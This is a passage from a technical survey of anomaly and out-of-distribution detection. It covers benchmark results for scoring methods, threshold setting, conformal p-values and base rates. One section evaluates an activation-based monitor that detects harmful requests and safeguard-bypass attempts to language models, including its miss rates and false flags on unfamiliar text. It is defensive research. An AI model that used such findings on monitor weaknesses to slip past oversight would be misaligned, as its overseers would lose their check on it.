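If αr is 9 for the pizza and 11 for the selfie, the pizza scores 0.26 and the selfie 0.99. The selfie scores higher because its features fit the main directions less well and its ordinary logits are lower.

### Scores from image-text models

A model such as CLIP turns images and captions into vectors that have a high similarity when the image and caption match. A developer can write one caption for each normal class, such as "a photo of a pizza", and use an image's similarity to each caption, divided by a temperature, as the logits. The developer can then use any logit-based score without training on the normal images.

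Suppose a photo of a pizza has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.18 to the captions for pizza, salad and soup, and a selfie has similarities of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18. With a temperature of 0.01, the largest softmax share is over 99.9% for the pizza and 67% for the selfie. But a selfie with similarities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.08 would get the same shares as the pizza, because softmax again depends only on the differences between the similarities.

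Adding captions for things outside the known classes can fix this. If the second selfie has a similarity of 0.28 to "a photo of a person", that caption gets more than 99.9% of the total. But the developer then has to guess what kinds of images may arrive, or use a vague caption such as "a photo of something", as Liznerski and colleagues did in their tests. Either way, the score depends on how well the model connects the images with words.

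### Results on near and far OOD inputs

Much of the research on these scores uses OpenOOD, a benchmark released in 2022 and extended in 2023 as version 1.5. It fixes the normal and foreign datasets and supplies trained classifiers, so researchers can compare scores on the same networks. Yahiaoui and colleagues followed its procedure, and the table shows some of their AUROCs in percent. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer. For ImageNet, the near OOD images come from collections called SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far ones include textures and photographs of plants and animals. For CIFAR-10, the near OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones include house numbers and handwritten digits.

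| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: near | far | ImageNet, ResNet-50: near | far | ImageNet, ViT-B/16: near | far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 | 73.5 | 86.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 79.0 | 92.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 | 80.1 | 92.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 | 74.1 | 90.8 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 | 77.0 | 92.8 |
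| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 | 53.2 | 51.6 |
| SCALE | 84.8 | 86.4 | 81.4 | 96.5 | – | – |
| Bounding boxes, weighted counts | 90.7 | 94.5 | 78.6 | 95.1 | 82.3 | 92.0 |

Far OOD images are easier to detect than near ones with nearly every score. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, SCALE was best for both kinds, but at a false alarm rate of 5% it missed 17% of the far images and 60% of the near ones. Maximum softmax missed 51% of the far images and 66% of the near ones, so work on better scores has helped much more with far OOD than with near.

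The ranking also depends heavily on the network. ASH was second on far images with ResNet-50 and close to chance with the transformer. The plain Mahalanobis score was the worst in the table with ResNet-50 but one of the better ones with the transformer. A developer therefore can't safely choose a score based on results from a different network.

The choice of layers can have opposite effects on the detection of near and far OOD inputs. When Yahiaoui and colleagues added features from four earlier layers to their bounding boxes on CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 83.5% to 89.9% for far images but fell from 79.6% to 76.2% for near ones. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which near OOD images share with the normal data.

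The gap between near and far OOD appears in medical records as well as photographs. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) tested 17 scores taken from trained classifiers and seven density-based methods on the records of tens of thousands of intensive-care patients. For far OOD they used patients from a different database, and the best methods detected these almost perfectly. For near OOD they split one database, for instance by treating patients over 70 as normal and younger ones as OOD. On this split, all the methods performed close to chance.

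Among the scores taken from classifiers, those based on distance did better than those based on confidence. With two of the three network types, some confidence scores did worse than chance even on far OOD patients, because the networks assigned them higher confidence than they assigned normal patients. With a transformer, every score beat chance.

No score is best for every task, so in *MetaOOD*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to predict which one will suit a new task. Their system learns from the past results of 11 detectors and uses a language model to represent written descriptions of the datasets and detectors. Its predictions rely on the new task resembling earlier ones.

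### Small covariate shifts

The foreign images in these benchmarks mostly belong to new classes. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, tested 14 scores on images that still show ImageNet classes but differ in other ways. The small shifts are ImageNet-V2, which repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs, and GenImage, which contains AI-generated pictures. The larger shifts are ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar damage, and ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sketches and other renderings. The table gives AUROCs in percent for some of the scores, all computed with ViT-B/16.

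| Score | ImageNet-V2 | GenImage | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 57.5 | 59.2 | 74.7 | 67.0 |
| Maximum logit | 56.0 | 56.2 | 74.9 | 74.8 |
| Energy | 54.3 | 53.2 | 73.7 | 72.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.6 | 59.4 | 75.1 | 86.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.3 | 59.5 | 75.0 | 86.0 |
| ViM | 57.9 | 56.0 | 76.3 | 87.1 |

None of the 14 scores exceeded 59% on ImageNet-V2 or 61% on GenImage. Low values are not always a fault. Li and colleagues note that designers build and train networks to give stable predictions under covariate shift, so detecting the shift from those predictions works against the design. But these scores are unreliable for finding generated images or early signs that a sensor is changing.

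The images do contain the information needed to detect the shift. DisCoPatch, a detector trained with examples of shifted images, reached 90.6% on ImageNet-V2 and 92.9% on GenImage. Gabetni and colleagues' own method needs no labelled examples of the shift, but it does need a pool of unlabelled images that includes some shifted ones. It starts with the images in the pool that look most and least like the reference data and gradually labels their neighbours. With features from the middle of the transformer, it averaged 97.9% on the two small shifts when half of the pool was shifted. With ResNet-50 features, it reached 84.6% on ImageNet-V2.

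### Unusual features, uncertain labels and foreign inputs

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas can't solve the problem, because these scores measure the wrong things. Distance scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, and confidence scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which class to choose. A user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution, but training a classifier only to separate the normal classes doesn't require it to learn that.

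Their clearest example is the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which gave dogs much the same features as cats. The network classified its three training classes with 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from normal images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

A classifier's confidence can be low on normal inputs and high on novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier rightly has low confidence in any single label, even though the photographs are normal. Li and colleagues found that confidence scores distinguished such photographs from images of new classes with AUROCs of only about 0.6. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Larger networks trained on ImageNet were similarly confident about pictures of striped textures.

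Across 14 networks and three foreign datasets, maximum softmax missed an average of 66.5% of foreign images at a 5% false alarm rate. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Confidence scores missed 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions, but these pairs have the same three labels as the training data. This is therefore a covariate shift, and many of the model's confident answers may have been correct. The scores missed 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset.

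### The oracle test and the choice of features

Li and colleagues ran an oracle test like Garrepalli's on four networks trained on ImageNet to find out how much of the error comes from the features. Their oracle was a linear classifier trained on the features of both normal and foreign images. Even this oracle made errors on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible for any score based on those features.

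"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, since a linear classifier is limited to flat boundaries and a more flexible one might separate the same features better. But the oracle has the advantage of being trained on foreign images, which ordinary scores lack.

Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features, the problem that Reiss and colleagues describe. Li and colleagues applied PCA to the normal and foreign features together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis score its best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average and nearly closed the gap to the oracle for the two transformers.

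A developer can't get this gain without knowing the foreign data. The best directions for detecting one dataset of new classes made the Mahalanobis score worse at detecting both textures and plants and animals. The relative Mahalanobis score and ViM are also meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions, but those directions have to be estimated from normal data alone. With the transformers, both methods did little or no better than the plain Mahalanobis score.

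Fitting the normal features more accurately does not solve this either. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis score with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary together. As they did so, the model fitted the normal features of a ResNet-50 less well, but its AUROC for detecting images of new classes steadily rose.

### Larger models, ensembles and outlier exposure

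Li and colleagues then tested several common remedies. Larger networks trained on more data detected foreign images better. On images of new classes, the miss rate of maximum softmax fell from 77% with a ResNet-50 to 56% with a very large transformer, DINOv2 ViT-G/14. But even with the large transformer, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect, and the best of six ordinary scores was lower still. Some of the gain from pretraining comes from the networks having already seen the foreign classes. In a comparison of 54 networks, the AUROC jumped for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the collection that had supplied the "new" classes.

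Another remedy compares predictions from several models, or from one model with parameters drawn from a probability distribution, and treats disagreement as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement reflects uncertainty about the parameters, which would vanish with unlimited normal data even though foreign inputs would still exist. They demonstrated this with a single layer trained on fixed features to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection performance fell towards that of a single ordinary model.

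The experiment did not include ensembles of full networks. Separately trained networks can give the same outputs on all the normal data but different outputs elsewhere, because the normal data do not fully determine a flexible network's outputs on other inputs. The objection is therefore more convincing for the single layer than for deep ensembles.

Outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look unlike the photographs used as outliers. It also made the CIFAR-10 classifier less accurate on normal images and reduced its accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%. Training a network to make low-confidence predictions on a broad collection of images can also lower its confidence on blurred or noisy versions of its own classes.

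Adding an explicit "other" class to a classifier had similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "other" but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Combining features and logits helped on textures but not consistently elsewhere. Adding the normalised Mahalanobis and softmax scores worked better than either alone for some networks, but neither this sum nor ViM was reliably better across datasets. If a foreign image has the same features as a normal one, it also has the same logits, so a hybrid score can't distinguish them.

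### How far the objection reaches

A score that doesn't measure foreignness directly can still be useful if foreign inputs usually have unusual features or uncertain labels, as far-OOD inputs often do. SCALE's AUROC of 96.5% on ImageNet and the near-perfect results on patients from another database are hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' description of the approach as fundamentally flawed, at least for users who mainly expect far-OOD inputs. Confidence scores can also suit users who only want to withhold doubtful answers.

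The objection also applies to detectors other than classifiers. No detector fitted only to normal data can learn how common an input is among out-of-distribution inputs, and Li and colleagues criticise generative models on the same grounds.

The objection matters most for near OOD inputs, where the benchmark results support it and the oracle test shows why a new formula can improve detection only to a limited extent. A developer who expects such inputs would probably gain more from a network with richer features, or from examples of what may arrive, than from switching scores.

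### Scoring a language model's activations

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) applies distance scores to the internal activations of language models. Most detectors of harmful text learn from labelled examples and may miss new kinds of attack. This method instead models about 206,000 safe examples and flags whatever departs from them.

1. The language model writes a response, and the detector records the activations in one layer at the last token. In a typical model these are about 4,000 numbers.
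2. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe activations with few active features, turns them into a list z of about 16,000 features, of which only about 100 are active.
3. A clustering method divides the safe examples into 50 to 200 groups, each with a mean μ_c.
4. The detector keeps only a set M of the features that are most often active on safe text, and finds the group c whose mean is nearest to z.
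5. The score is s(x) = Σ_{j∈M} |z_j − μ_{c,j}|.

The unsupervised detector was tested on requests for harmful content, hateful language and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. On five language models with at least 8 billion parameters, its AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught between 26% and 68% of unsafe cases, and the classifier caught at least 90%.

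Chen and colleagues attribute the success to local sparsity, where similar inputs share a small set of active features. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Their detector's AUROC averaged 0.904 over the five models, almost the same as that of an ordinary Gaussian mixture fitted to the raw activations (0.903). A version that chose the features separately for each group, which should suit local sparsity better, reached only 0.790. A more elaborate version that learned each group's features reached 0.909.

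Unfamiliar harmless text caused a larger problem. Chen and colleagues added everyday sentence-completion exercises and helpful conversations from sources absent from the reference data. At the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe text, the detector flagged between 12% and 92% of this new text, depending on the language model. When the new text was counted as safe, the AUROC ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 across the six language models tested and was below chance for three of them. Much unfamiliar text is harmless, but the detector was measuring unfamiliarity, as one would expect from Li and colleagues' argument.

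A small labelled sample largely corrected this. Unsafe text and new harmless text tend to fall into different groups, so Chen and colleagues replaced the score in each group c with a_c · s(x) + b_c. They fitted the two constants using 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones. The constants have to differ between groups because applying the same increasing formula to every group would leave the ranking unchanged. a_c can be negative, which helps in groups where unsafe text lies closer to the mean than safe text does.

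The AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99 for both the simple and the more elaborate detector, and the simple one flagged at most about 4% of the new harmless text. Even with only about ten labelled examples of each kind, the simple detector's AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.89. But the labelled examples came from the same sources as the test, so these figures do not measure how well the corrected detector would handle another new kind of harmless text or a new kind of attack.

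## Setting the threshold from normal data

A developer with only normal data can choose a threshold by its false alarm rate but not by its miss rate. For Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, the basic question about any threshold is how often the detector will flag normal inputs by mistake (*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, 2026).

### Quantiles of held-out scores

The usual rule needs only calibration data, which are normal inputs that the developer kept out of the fitting. The developer scores these inputs and sets the threshold at the 95% quantile, the lowest score for which at least 95% of the scores are at or below it. With 1,000 calibration scores in increasing order, this is the 950th. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the same rule in *DSDE* for a general false alarm rate α.

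Reusing the reference data to set the threshold makes it too low, because the model has already adapted to those inputs. In the extreme case of the nearest-neighbour score, every reference input is its own nearest neighbour at distance 0, so the threshold would be 0 and the detector would flag almost every new input.

Models with fitted parameters have a milder version of the problem. Suppose an engineer fits a Gaussian to 100 readings with 20 features each. The squared Mahalanobis distance averages 19.8 for those readings but 25.6 for new readings from the same distribution, because the estimated mean and covariance also fit the random variation in the sample. If the engineer sets the threshold so that 5% of the fitted readings exceed it, about 29% of new readings will be flagged.

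### Theoretical cutoffs, assumed shares and elbows

Some developers derive the threshold from an assumed distribution of scores instead. *FourStat* (2026), a paper on anomalies in time series, lists a common version that uses the mean and standard deviation of the training scores. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean flags 0.13% of normal inputs if the scores are Gaussian and 1.8% if they follow an exponential distribution. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, the share could be as high as 10%.

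For squared Mahalanobis distances, the chi-squared distribution gives a cutoff that depends on the number of features. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) shows that a fixed cutoff of three standard deviations rejects more normal readings as the number of features grows. If the readings are Gaussian, 0.3% of normal ones lie beyond that distance with one feature, 17% with six, and nearly all with 36, because the typical distance from the mean grows like the square root of the number of features.

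Asadi's detector counts how many readings in a batch lie too far from every component of a Gaussian mixture. With a fixed distance cutoff, it classed every reading as too far on data with 36 and 64 features, so it could not tell clean batches from batches with 10% anomalies. Chi-squared cutoffs raised its AUROC from 0.50 to 1.00 with 36 features and to 0.89 with 64.

Even the right formula gives the intended false-alarm rate only if the developer knows the mean and covariance exactly. In the example with 20 features, where both are estimated from 100 readings, the chi-squared cutoff for 5% false alarms is 31.4, but about 23% of new normal readings exceed it.

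Another approach is to guess what fraction f of the data is anomalous and flag the fraction f with the highest scores, as *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) suggests. The `contamination` parameter in scikit-learn works this way. The detector flags that share of the data even if the guess is wrong. With f set to 5%, it flags 500 of 10,000 inputs. If only 100 are anomalous, at least 400 of the flags are false alarms, and if 1,000 are, it misses at least 500.

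A developer can also set the threshold at a natural break in the scores. Mozharovskyi and Valla (2024), in *Anomaly detection using data depth*, describe two rules for this, both of which start by plotting the scores in order. The elbow rule puts the threshold where a gentle slope meets a steep one, and the gap rule puts it in an empty stretch between low and high scores. They warn that the choice becomes ambiguous if the plot has no clear bend or gap. In one of their simulations, with 90 normal points and a tight cluster of 10 anomalies, one scoring method left a gap between the two groups, while another made them practically impossible to separate.

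These plots are harder to use when all the data are normal, because the highest scores tend to be far apart anyway. If scores follow an exponential distribution with standard deviation 1, the gap between the two highest averages 1, while the gap between the tenth and eleventh highest averages 0.1. A developer looking for a break will therefore often find one among normal inputs. Neither rule gives the developer an error rate.

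### Extreme value theory for very small rates

If staff can tolerate only one false alarm in 10,000 normal inputs, 1,000 calibration scores are too few to set the threshold. Even the highest score is too low, since about one in 1,000 new normal inputs will exceed it. *Bounded AUKS* (2026) notes that such extreme quantiles are unstable even when there are enough scores to compute them, because so few scores determine them.

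Extreme value theory extrapolates beyond the observed scores. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high level approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. *When lookout sees crackle* (2026) sets out the theorems behind this result, which do for extremes roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. The peaks-over-threshold method, which *FourStat* credits to Siffer and colleagues (2017), uses it as follows:

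1. Choose a preliminary level u, such as the 98% quantile of the n calibration scores.
2. Take the n_u scores above u and compute their excesses, y = s − u.
3. Fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood. Under this distribution, the chance that an excess is larger than y is (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. At ξ = 0 the chance becomes e^(−y/σ).
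4. For a target false alarm rate q, set the threshold to t = u + (σ/ξ) · [(qn/n_u)^(−ξ) − 1].

The formula in step 4 comes from multiplying n_u/n, the share of scores above u, by the chance that such a score also exceeds t, then setting the product equal to q and solving for t.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 scores lie above u = 10, with σ = 1 and ξ = 0.1. A target of one false alarm in 10,000 then gives a threshold of 17.0. The threshold would be 15.3 with ξ = 0 and 19.4 with ξ = 0.2. An estimate of ξ from 200 excesses has a standard error of about 0.08, so errors of 0.1 are common. If the developer used 15.3 and the true ξ were 0.2, the false alarm rate would be over five times the target.

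A higher u makes the Pareto approximation more accurate, as *Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025) points out, but leaves fewer excesses to fit. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) warns that estimates of ξ can be unstable in small samples when ξ is negative, which is the case for scores with an upper limit. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the top 2% of scores, requires at least 30 excesses, and describes its 1% target as a tail probability, not a guaranteed false alarm rate.

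A target rate also doesn't show how many flags are correct. *A Statistical-AI Framework for Detecting Transient Flares in SDSS Stripe 82* (2026) applies the method to 9,104 quasars, the bright centres of distant galaxies. A false alarm probability of 1% gave 92 candidate flares, or 1.0% of the quasars. About as many would exceed that threshold if none had flared, so a later stage has to filter the candidates.

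Asadi compared target and actual false alarm rates for Gaussian mixtures on seven datasets, of which the table shows six.

| Data | Features | Actual rate, target 1% | Actual rate, target 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web traffic | 3 | 0.96% | 0.01% |
| Mammography | 6 | 1.08% | 0.16% |
| Space shuttle | 9 | 1.14% | 0.09% |
| Pen-written digits | 16 | 1.12% | 0.16% |
| Satellite images | 36 | 1.78% | 0.38% |
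| Scanned digits | 64 | 4.13% | 1.21% |

Asadi set the threshold using scores from the same data used to fit the model, which probably explains much of the excess in the false alarm rates in the last two rows. Asadi attributes the high rates to poor density estimates in many dimensions, but a poor estimate need not raise the false alarm rate if the developer sets the threshold on fresh data.

### Conformal p-values

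Conformal methods guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate without assuming any shape for the scores. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the calibration scores. The conformal p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1),

and the detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α. With n = 99 and α = 5%, the numerator can be at most 5, so the detector flags x if at most four calibration scores reach its own.

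The guarantee requires the calibration inputs and a new normal input to be exchangeable, which means that putting them in a different order does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card affects what can come next. Readings from a machine that is slowly heating up are not, because later readings tend to be higher. The proof takes five steps:

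1. The developer fits the score on the reference data alone. The same fixed rule therefore scores the calibration inputs and the new input, and their n + 1 scores are exchangeable too.
2. Suppose that no two scores are equal, and let R be the new score's rank, counting from the highest. By exchangeability, R is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n + 1.
3. R is 1 plus the number of calibration scores above the new one, so p(x) = R/(n + 1).
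4. The detector flags x if R ≤ α(n + 1). The probability of this is α(n + 1), rounded down to a whole number and divided by n + 1, which is at most α.
5. If some scores are equal, p(x) counts every tied calibration score as though it were higher. This can only make p(x) larger than it would be if chance decided the order of tied scores, so the limit still holds.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) uses the equivalent threshold, which is the calibration score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, when the scores are sorted in increasing order. The difference from the ordinary quantile matters in small samples. With 20 calibration scores, the ordinary 95% quantile is the 19th score, which a new normal input exceeds with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The conformal threshold is the 20th score, which a new normal input exceeds with probability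 1/21, or 4.8%.

The proof does not assume that the score can tell anomalies from normal inputs. With random scores, the detector would still flag at most 5% of normal inputs, but it would miss about 95% of anomalies. The guarantee also applies to one input at a time and does not limit the share of flags that are false alarms.

With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). The detector therefore needs at least 19 calibration inputs to flag anything at the 5% level, and at least 9,999 at a limit of one in 10,000. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software can produce smaller p-values by smoothing the calibration scores, but this gives up the guarantee, much as extreme value theory does.

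Their software can also avoid dividing scarce data into separate samples for fitting and calibration. In cross-conformal methods, the developer splits the data into, say, ten parts and fits the detector ten times, leaving out a different part each time. Every input in the data gets a score from a model fitted without it. Bootstrap versions use random resamples instead of fixed parts. Both take more computation than a single split, and their guarantees are weaker or only approximate.

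### From the average rate to one detector's rate

The 5% limit holds on average over all the calibration samples that the developer might have drawn. The developer has only one sample, and its highest scores may be unusually low or high by chance. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out that some users will therefore exceed the limit for as long as they keep the same calibration data.

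If the scores are continuous and the inputs are independent, the exact distribution of a detector's false alarm rate is known. Each of the n calibration scores has some probability of being exceeded by the score of a new normal input, and these n probabilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With n = 99 and α = 5%, the threshold is the fifth-highest calibration score, so the false alarm rate is the fifth-smallest of these probabilities. It follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. In general, the distribution is Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down.

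The table gives the results for α = 5%.

| Calibration inputs | Flag if at most this many scores reach the new one | Standard deviation of the rate | Rate that one detector in ten exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 4.8 points | 11.4% |
| 99 | 4 | 2.2 points | 7.9% |
| 999 | 49 | 0.7 points | 5.9% |
| 9,999 | 499 | 0.2 points | 5.3% |

Smaller target rates need more calibration data. Bates and colleagues note that the standard deviation, as a fraction of the target rate α, is roughly 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration inputs. Reducing it to a tenth of the target takes about 2,000 inputs for a rate of 5% and 100,000 for a rate of 0.1%.

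A stricter rule gives the developer more certainty. With 999 calibration inputs, the developer can be at least 90% sure that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 5% by flagging an input only if at most 40 calibration scores are equal to or higher than its own. The average false-alarm rate is then 4.1%. With 99 calibration inputs, the limit is one score and the average rate is 2%, so the detector will miss more anomalies.

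These calculations hold for a threshold rule that the developer fixes in advance. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers every threshold at once, so it still holds if the developer compares several and then picks one. Let F(t) be the true share of normal inputs with scores up to t, and F̂(t) the share in the calibration sample. For n independent calibration inputs, the probability that the two differ by more than ε at any t is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

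ε = √(log(2/δ) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the false alarm rate at every threshold is therefore within ε of the share of calibration scores above that threshold. At 90% confidence (δ = 0.1), ε is 12.3 percentage points with 99 calibration inputs and 3.9 with 999. Reducing ε to one point takes about 15,000 inputs.

The DKW margin is the same size at every threshold, so it is nearly useless for very small rates. Bates and colleagues use a margin that is narrower for small p-values. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% certainty, their margin raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The DKW margin raises the smallest possible p-value to about 0.04.

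Bomatter and colleagues apply the DKW inequality to their noise test, whose score is the higher of two statistics' ranks. A threshold of 95% on this score does not give 5% false alarms; it would give 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, if the two statistics were independent. They therefore use half of the calibration images to compute the ranks and the other half to set the threshold. With 5,000 images in total, their formula gives 95% certainty that the false-alarm rate will exceed its target by no more than 14.6 percentage points. The actual rates in their tests were close to the target.

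Most of that margin covers error in the ranks. A developer can leave that error out by using the first half of the images to fix the ranks and the other 2,500 to set the threshold. The combined score is then fixed before the second half is used, so the DKW margin is only 2.7 points.

### Thresholds for groups and classes

A detector can meet its overall target for false alarms and still work badly for some kinds of normal input. If a group makes up 10% of normal inputs and no other group causes any false alarms, the detector can flag half of the group and still have an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. More calibration data with the same mix doesn't help, because it only makes the overall rate more precise.

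Group-wise thresholds solve this by comparing each new input only with calibration inputs from its own group. If group g has n_g calibration inputs, the p-value is

p(x) = (1 + number of scores in group g at least as high as s(x)) / (n_g + 1).

The same proof then applies within each group if the group's calibration inputs and new normal inputs are exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this approach Mondrian conformal prediction.

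Group-wise thresholds leave a smaller sample for each threshold. Splitting 990 calibration inputs into ten equal groups raises the standard deviation of the false alarm rate from about 0.7 points overall to 2.2 in each group. A group with fewer than 19 calibration inputs gets no flags at the 5% level. Group-wise thresholds can also increase misses. If normal night images have higher scores than daytime ones, their threshold will be higher too, and more foreign inputs will pass at night.

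The developer must be able to identify the group of a new input. This is easy when the groups are day and night, but not when they are the true classes of images, because the true class is what the classifier is trying to determine. One option is to group inputs by predicted class. This limits false alarms among images the classifier labels as cats, but not necessarily among images that actually show cats.

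To keep the false-alarm rate for every class at or below α, the developer can compute an image's p-value against each class's calibration inputs and flag the image only if every p-value is at most α. The detector then flags a real cat only if its cat p-value is at most α, which happens with probability at most α. Images from outside the known classes become harder to detect, because they have to look unusual for every class.

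Chen and colleagues face a similar trade-off in dividing safe text into groups for their harmful-text detector. Larger groups mix different kinds of text, but smaller ones make the estimates within each group less reliable. Their unsupervised detector applies one threshold to all the groups. If the groups were equal in size, each would have about 1,000 to 4,000 examples, and a similar number of fresh safe examples per group would be enough to set a fairly precise 5% threshold for each.

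### Contaminated calibration data

This section has so far assumed that every calibration input is normal, but in practice some may be anomalies that nobody noticed. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that this usually makes a detector flag too few inputs. Anomalies tend to have high scores, so including them in the calibration data raises the threshold, which reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more anomalies.

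Suppose the calibration sample has 970 normal inputs and 30 outliers, and the outliers have the highest scores. At a target rate of 5%, the threshold is the 50th-highest score, which is the 20th-highest among the normal inputs. The false alarm rate then averages 2.1%. At a target of 2%, the threshold is the 20th-highest score, which belongs to an outlier. The false alarm rate falls to at most 0.1%, and the detector misses every anomaly with a score no higher than that outlier's. Outliers in the calibration sample therefore do the most damage when the target rate is below their share of the sample.

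Bashari and colleagues prove a general limit. With n₀ normal inputs and n₁ outliers in the calibration data,

false alarm rate ≤ α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) · (1 − α − F₁),

where F₁ is the expected share of those outliers that score no higher than the threshold. If F₁ is below 1 − α, the rate stays under its target. The limit rises above α only if fewer than a share α of the outliers exceed the threshold, so that the detector flags them less often than it should flag normal inputs. This can happen with a poor score, such as the likelihood of a flow that rates house numbers as more normal than its own training images, or if somebody chooses the outliers to deceive the detector.

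The formula also shows that contamination can lower the false-alarm rate far more than it can raise it. Since F₁ cannot exceed 1, contamination can raise the limit by at most α · n₁/(n₀ + 1). In the example with 30 outliers, the worst case raises a 2% rate to 2.06%. But the same 30 outliers can also prevent nearly all false alarms and, with them, most detections.

Removing the highest calibration scores without checking them causes too many normal inputs to be flagged, because some of those scores belong to normal inputs. If the score could not distinguish outliers from normal inputs at all, removing the top 3% and then setting a 1% threshold on the rest would flag about 4% of normal inputs. Bashari and colleagues recommend labelling the highest-scoring inputs by hand and removing only the real outliers.

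The test used CIFAR-10 as the normal data and outliers from six other image collections, with a nearest-neighbour score and a target rate of 1%. The reference data had the same share of outliers as the calibration data. In the table, the three figures in each cell are for contamination of 1%, 3% and 5%. The last column compares the number of outliers caught with the number caught using untreated calibration data.

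| Treatment of the calibration data | False alarm rate | Outliers caught, relative to no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.4% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Remove every outlier (needs full labels) | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.9% | 1.17, 1.55, 1.96 |
| Remove the highest scores unchecked | 1.7%, 2.7%, 3.6% | 1.66, 2.79, 4.16 |
| Label the 50 highest scores and remove the outliers | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.8% | 1.17, 1.52, 1.79 |
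| Label 50 random inputs and keep only the normal ones | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0, 0, 0 |

With 5% contamination, a clean calibration sample would have nearly doubled the number of outliers caught. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring inputs achieved most of this gain. Labelling 50 inputs to build a small clean sample instead achieved nothing, because 50 calibration inputs cannot produce a p-value below 1/51, or about 2%.

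## Missed anomalies, rare anomalies and repeated tests

A threshold set on normal data controls how many normal inputs the detector flags. It doesn't determine what share of the flags are correct, because that also depends on how common anomalies are. It also doesn't limit how many anomalies the detector misses, which depends on the scores they receive.

### The base rate

Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is anomalous and a detector catches 95% of anomalies with a false alarm rate of 5%. Among 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 anomalies and 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

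Even if the detector caught all 100 anomalies, the share of flags that are correct would still be under 2%. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 1999. In his example, one audit record in 50,000 belongs to an attack. Even a detector that catches every attack needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its flags to be correct.

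### Weighing false alarms against misses

A developer can work out which inputs to flag if they know how much harm each false alarm and each missed anomaly causes, what share of inputs are anomalous and how anomalies are distributed. Let p be that share, f₀(x) the density of normal inputs and f₁(x) the density of anomalies.

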